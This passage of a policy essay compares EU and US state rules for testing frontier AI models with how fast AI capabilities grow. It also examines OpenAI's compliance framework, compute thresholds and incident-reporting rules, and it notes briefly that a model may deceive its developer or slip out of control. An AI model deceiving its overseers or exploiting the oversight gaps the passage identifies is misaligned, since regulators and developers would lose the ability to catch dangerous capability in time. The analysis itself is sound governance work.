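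A developer that has both can compare the expected date with its lead time. This could prevent the problem OpenAI had with Astra, when the company had a threshold but no standard for the response. However, the Code requires only a high-level description of the safeguards, which may be too vague to build them from.

The estimate also has some legal force, because the Code requires a developer to take measures when it can reasonably foresee that the risks will "soon" become unacceptable. But the Code doesn't define "soon" or give a probability at which preparation must start. If the safeguards take six months to build, a developer that reads "soon" as one month will start five months late.

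### Updates after release

Before selling a model in the EU, a developer writes a Model Report explaining to the AI Office why the risks are acceptable. It must update the report if that explanation no longer holds, for example because of further training, new tools, more inference compute or a serious incident. If the developer changes the model itself, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. If the cause is outside its control, such as a better scaffold someone else publishes, it has "a reasonable amount of time" to finish the assessment.

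A developer must also update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months, based on a full assessment. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances haven't changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for every risk. Leading companies tend to release new models more often than every six months, and each new model needs its own assessment. The six-month rule therefore matters most for a model that stays on the market while users find better ways to use it.

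To count as similarly safe, a model must score no higher than an earlier reference model on quick benchmarks of general ability and of the dangerous ability, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. The model doesn't qualify if the developer foresees a materially different way for it to cause harm or knows of any other difference that would materially increase the risk. The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code appeared or have gone through a full assessment. For a similarly safe model, the developer can skip the six-month updates and doesn't have to give independent evaluators free access after release.

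These lighter rules make sense for a smaller and cheaper version of an existing model, but they rely on benchmarks that can still measure differences between models. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, so a model much better at hacking could not score higher on that test. The Code partly guards against this by requiring state-of-the-art benchmarks and a margin for measurement error. A bigger weakness is that the developer has six months to find another reference model or apply the full rules if the original turns out not to be safe. The developer must still correct a Model Report whose reasoning has failed, but a dangerous model could keep its other exemptions during that time.

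### The three state laws

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must publish a safety framework, comply with it and review it at least once a year. The framework must describe how the developer defines and tests for dangerous capabilities, but the law doesn't set the thresholds or a testing schedule. If the developer materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Large developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments by the time they deploy a new or substantially modified model.

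Giving a model to outsiders mainly for testing doesn't count as deployment, and neither does using it inside the company. California requires a large developer to send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months "or pursuant to another reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses. The state can learn about a risk from these confidential summaries, but they come after the assessment, so the requirement doesn't make the company check a model before staff start using it.

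New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* describes the same yearly review and 30-day rule as California's, along with a new office to enforce the law. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds that this office can make rules.

Illinois' SB 315 added independent audits, which lawmakers had left out of the final versions of the other two laws, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. A large developer must hire an outside auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* explains that the auditor checks whether the company substantially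 complies with the law and whether its internal controls work. The company must publish a summary and a redacted report. Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) adds that developers must send the state "regular" summaries of their assessments of internal use.

Deadlines for reporting incidents are much shorter. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours and California 15 days, while the Code allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. But California's narrow definition of a critical safety incident covers loss of control only if someone dies or is injured, and a model deceiving its developer only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The break-in at Hugging Face may not have met that definition. It fits the Code's category more easily because that category explicitly includes cyberattacks.

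### Doublings between checks

The table converts the intervals into doublings of the time horizon, at the four-month and 89-day rates.

| Law | Required check | Interval | Doublings at 4 months | Doublings at 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Lighter tests at trigger points | The developer chooses | No fixed limit | No fixed limit |
| EU Code | Updated report on a leading model | 6 months | 1.5 | 2.1 |
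| EU Code | Assessment of the framework | 12 months | 3 | 4.1 |
| California | Summary of risks from internal use | 3 months, or another reasonable schedule | 0.75 | 1.0 |
| California, New York, Illinois | Review of the framework | 12 months | 3 | 4.1 |
| Illinois | Independent audit | 12 months | 3 | 4.1 |
| Illinois | First audit duty, counted from the law's passage | 19 months | 4.8 | 6.5 |

The Code's six-month update interval matches the testing interval in the earlier example of a ten-month buffer, so a developer that tested no more often would need a buffer of 2.5 doublings at the four-month rate. If it tested its models only when it reviewed its framework, the buffer would grow from ten months to 16, or four doublings. The alarm for a 40-hour threshold would then have to go off at two and a half hours, or at just under an hour at the 89-day rate.

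Illinois' legislature passed SB 315 on 29 May 2026, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026). If horizons double every four months, they will be about 27 times as long when the audit duty begins as they were when the bill passed. An auditor who finished at the end of 2028 would report almost eight doublings after passage.

That is less serious than it sounds, because these auditors check whether a company follows its procedures, such as running the tests it promised. This doesn't become harder to check as models improve. But a yearly audit can reveal a missed test only long afterwards, so it can't replace the test as a warning.

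### How OpenAI turned the duties into procedure

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how it complies with the EU Code and California's law. Its older Preparedness Framework remains the basis for its own safety decisions. The new document follows the Code closely in places, but some of the wording is weaker:

| The Code | OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|
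| Update the report on a leading model every six months, with exceptions | "Determine whether to update" it every six months |
| Exception if capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed | Exception if capabilities "have not materially changed" |
| Run lighter tests at trigger points throughout the model's life | "May from time to time" run them |
| Estimate when a model will exceed the highest tier reached | Gives no estimate |
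| Assess the framework every 12 months | The same |

The difference in the second row matters for gains after release. The Code counts tools and computing power as affordances, so a model counts as changed when its users get a much better harness or a larger token budget. Under OpenAI's wording, the company could argue that the model's capabilities are the same and no update is due. That argument would be hard to reconcile with another part of OpenAI's document, which treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do.

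OpenAI's two examples of trigger points are the release of an updated model and a reason to believe that the risk has changed. Neither sets a date or an amount of compute at which staff must test a model still in training. A company can be more specific. METR's sample framework for the Code (METR, 2025) includes set trigger points during development and estimates of when a company might reach higher tiers.

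OpenAI describes its document as a public summary of the framework required by the Code. The AI Office receives the unredacted version, which may contain the estimates and a fuller testing schedule. The public would still have benefited from an estimate for hacking, because the new framework's top hacking tier has almost the same definition as Critical, and ten weeks after publication OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical.

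### Which models the laws cover

These duties apply only to developers whose models qualify, and all these laws use training compute at least partly to decide which models do. The EU presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. California's threshold is $10^{26}$, and New York's is the same, according to Davis Polk. Both states count later fine-tuning as well as the original training run, and California explicitly includes reinforcement learning, so a company can't stay below the threshold by doing most of its training in a second stage.

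A fixed compute threshold can cover too many models. The experts who led drafting of the Code's safety chapter had assumed only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it. On the day the Code came out, they warned that hundreds of models might exceed $10^{25}$ operations within a few years, many far from the frontier. They wanted the Commission to update the threshold, consider measures of capability, and let developers quickly contest the presumption.

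The $10^{26}$ threshold can also miss dangerous models. If training efficiency improves between 3-fold and 16-fold a year, a capability that takes $10^{27}$ operations today will fall below the threshold in about ten months to two years. Distillation could shorten that time, because California's definition doesn't mention the compute used to train the larger model whose outputs a developer trains on.

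Inference compute has a similar effect. By Toby Ord's rule of thumb, a model matches one with ten times the training compute when

$$k^{0.7} = 10, \qquad k \approx 27$$

where $k$ is the increase in inference compute. A model just below the EU's threshold, run with 27 times the usual compute, would therefore perform about as well as one at the states' threshold. That is not much more than the increase in AISI's hacking tests.

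The law may also not cover the company that builds the scaffold. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that businesses that only build on other companies' models are not frontier developers. New York would therefore place no duties of this kind on someone like Johan Land, who combined three companies' models into a stronger system.

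The strictest state duties also apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. In California, a smaller company that trains a model above the compute threshold must publish basic facts, such as its release date and intended uses, but doesn't need a safety framework. The state's legislature acknowledged in the law that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier might later pose catastrophic risks, and that this might require another law. If open-weight models keep catching up at their recent rate, this could happen within months of a leading company building a dangerous model.

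### Whether law can keep up

The compute thresholds are the best evidence that law is too slow for AI. From January 2027, California's technology department must advise the legislature every year on whether to update the definitions. A year is three doublings at the four-month rate, and the legislature must then act on the advice. The Code's drafters suggested reviewing it about every two years, or six doublings, with emergency updates in rare cases. They also worried that the AI Office had nobody assigned to follow developments at the frontier.

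A law can, however, require companies to keep testing and leave the thresholds, which go out of date, to documents that are quicker to revise. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) credits the Code with turning the Act's general duties into concrete standards. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin sees the Code's lighter tests as a way to build an "always on" safety culture. Because the Code requires state-of-the-art methods, developers have to update their tests as methods improve, without waiting for an amendment. The duty to protect a model's weights from theft also changes as open models improve, because a developer is exempt if a more capable model is already free to download.

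California's law makes a company's own framework enforceable. If a large developer promises to test every three months and doesn't, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That is at most 0.2 percent of the revenue of any company large enough to face it, so the publicity might matter more than the money. The law also gives companies a reason to write vague commitments, since a company that says it "may" run tests can hardly violate its framework by not running them.

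Leaving the thresholds to company documents is still the better approach, provided the law sets a minimum for what companies must promise in them. A legislature can't know which hacking test will be informative in two years, but it can require every framework to state a maximum interval between tests and a rule for shortening it when progress speeds up. Anthropic's fourfold rule stated both in one sentence. New York's new office may be well placed to set such a minimum because it can write rules without new legislation.
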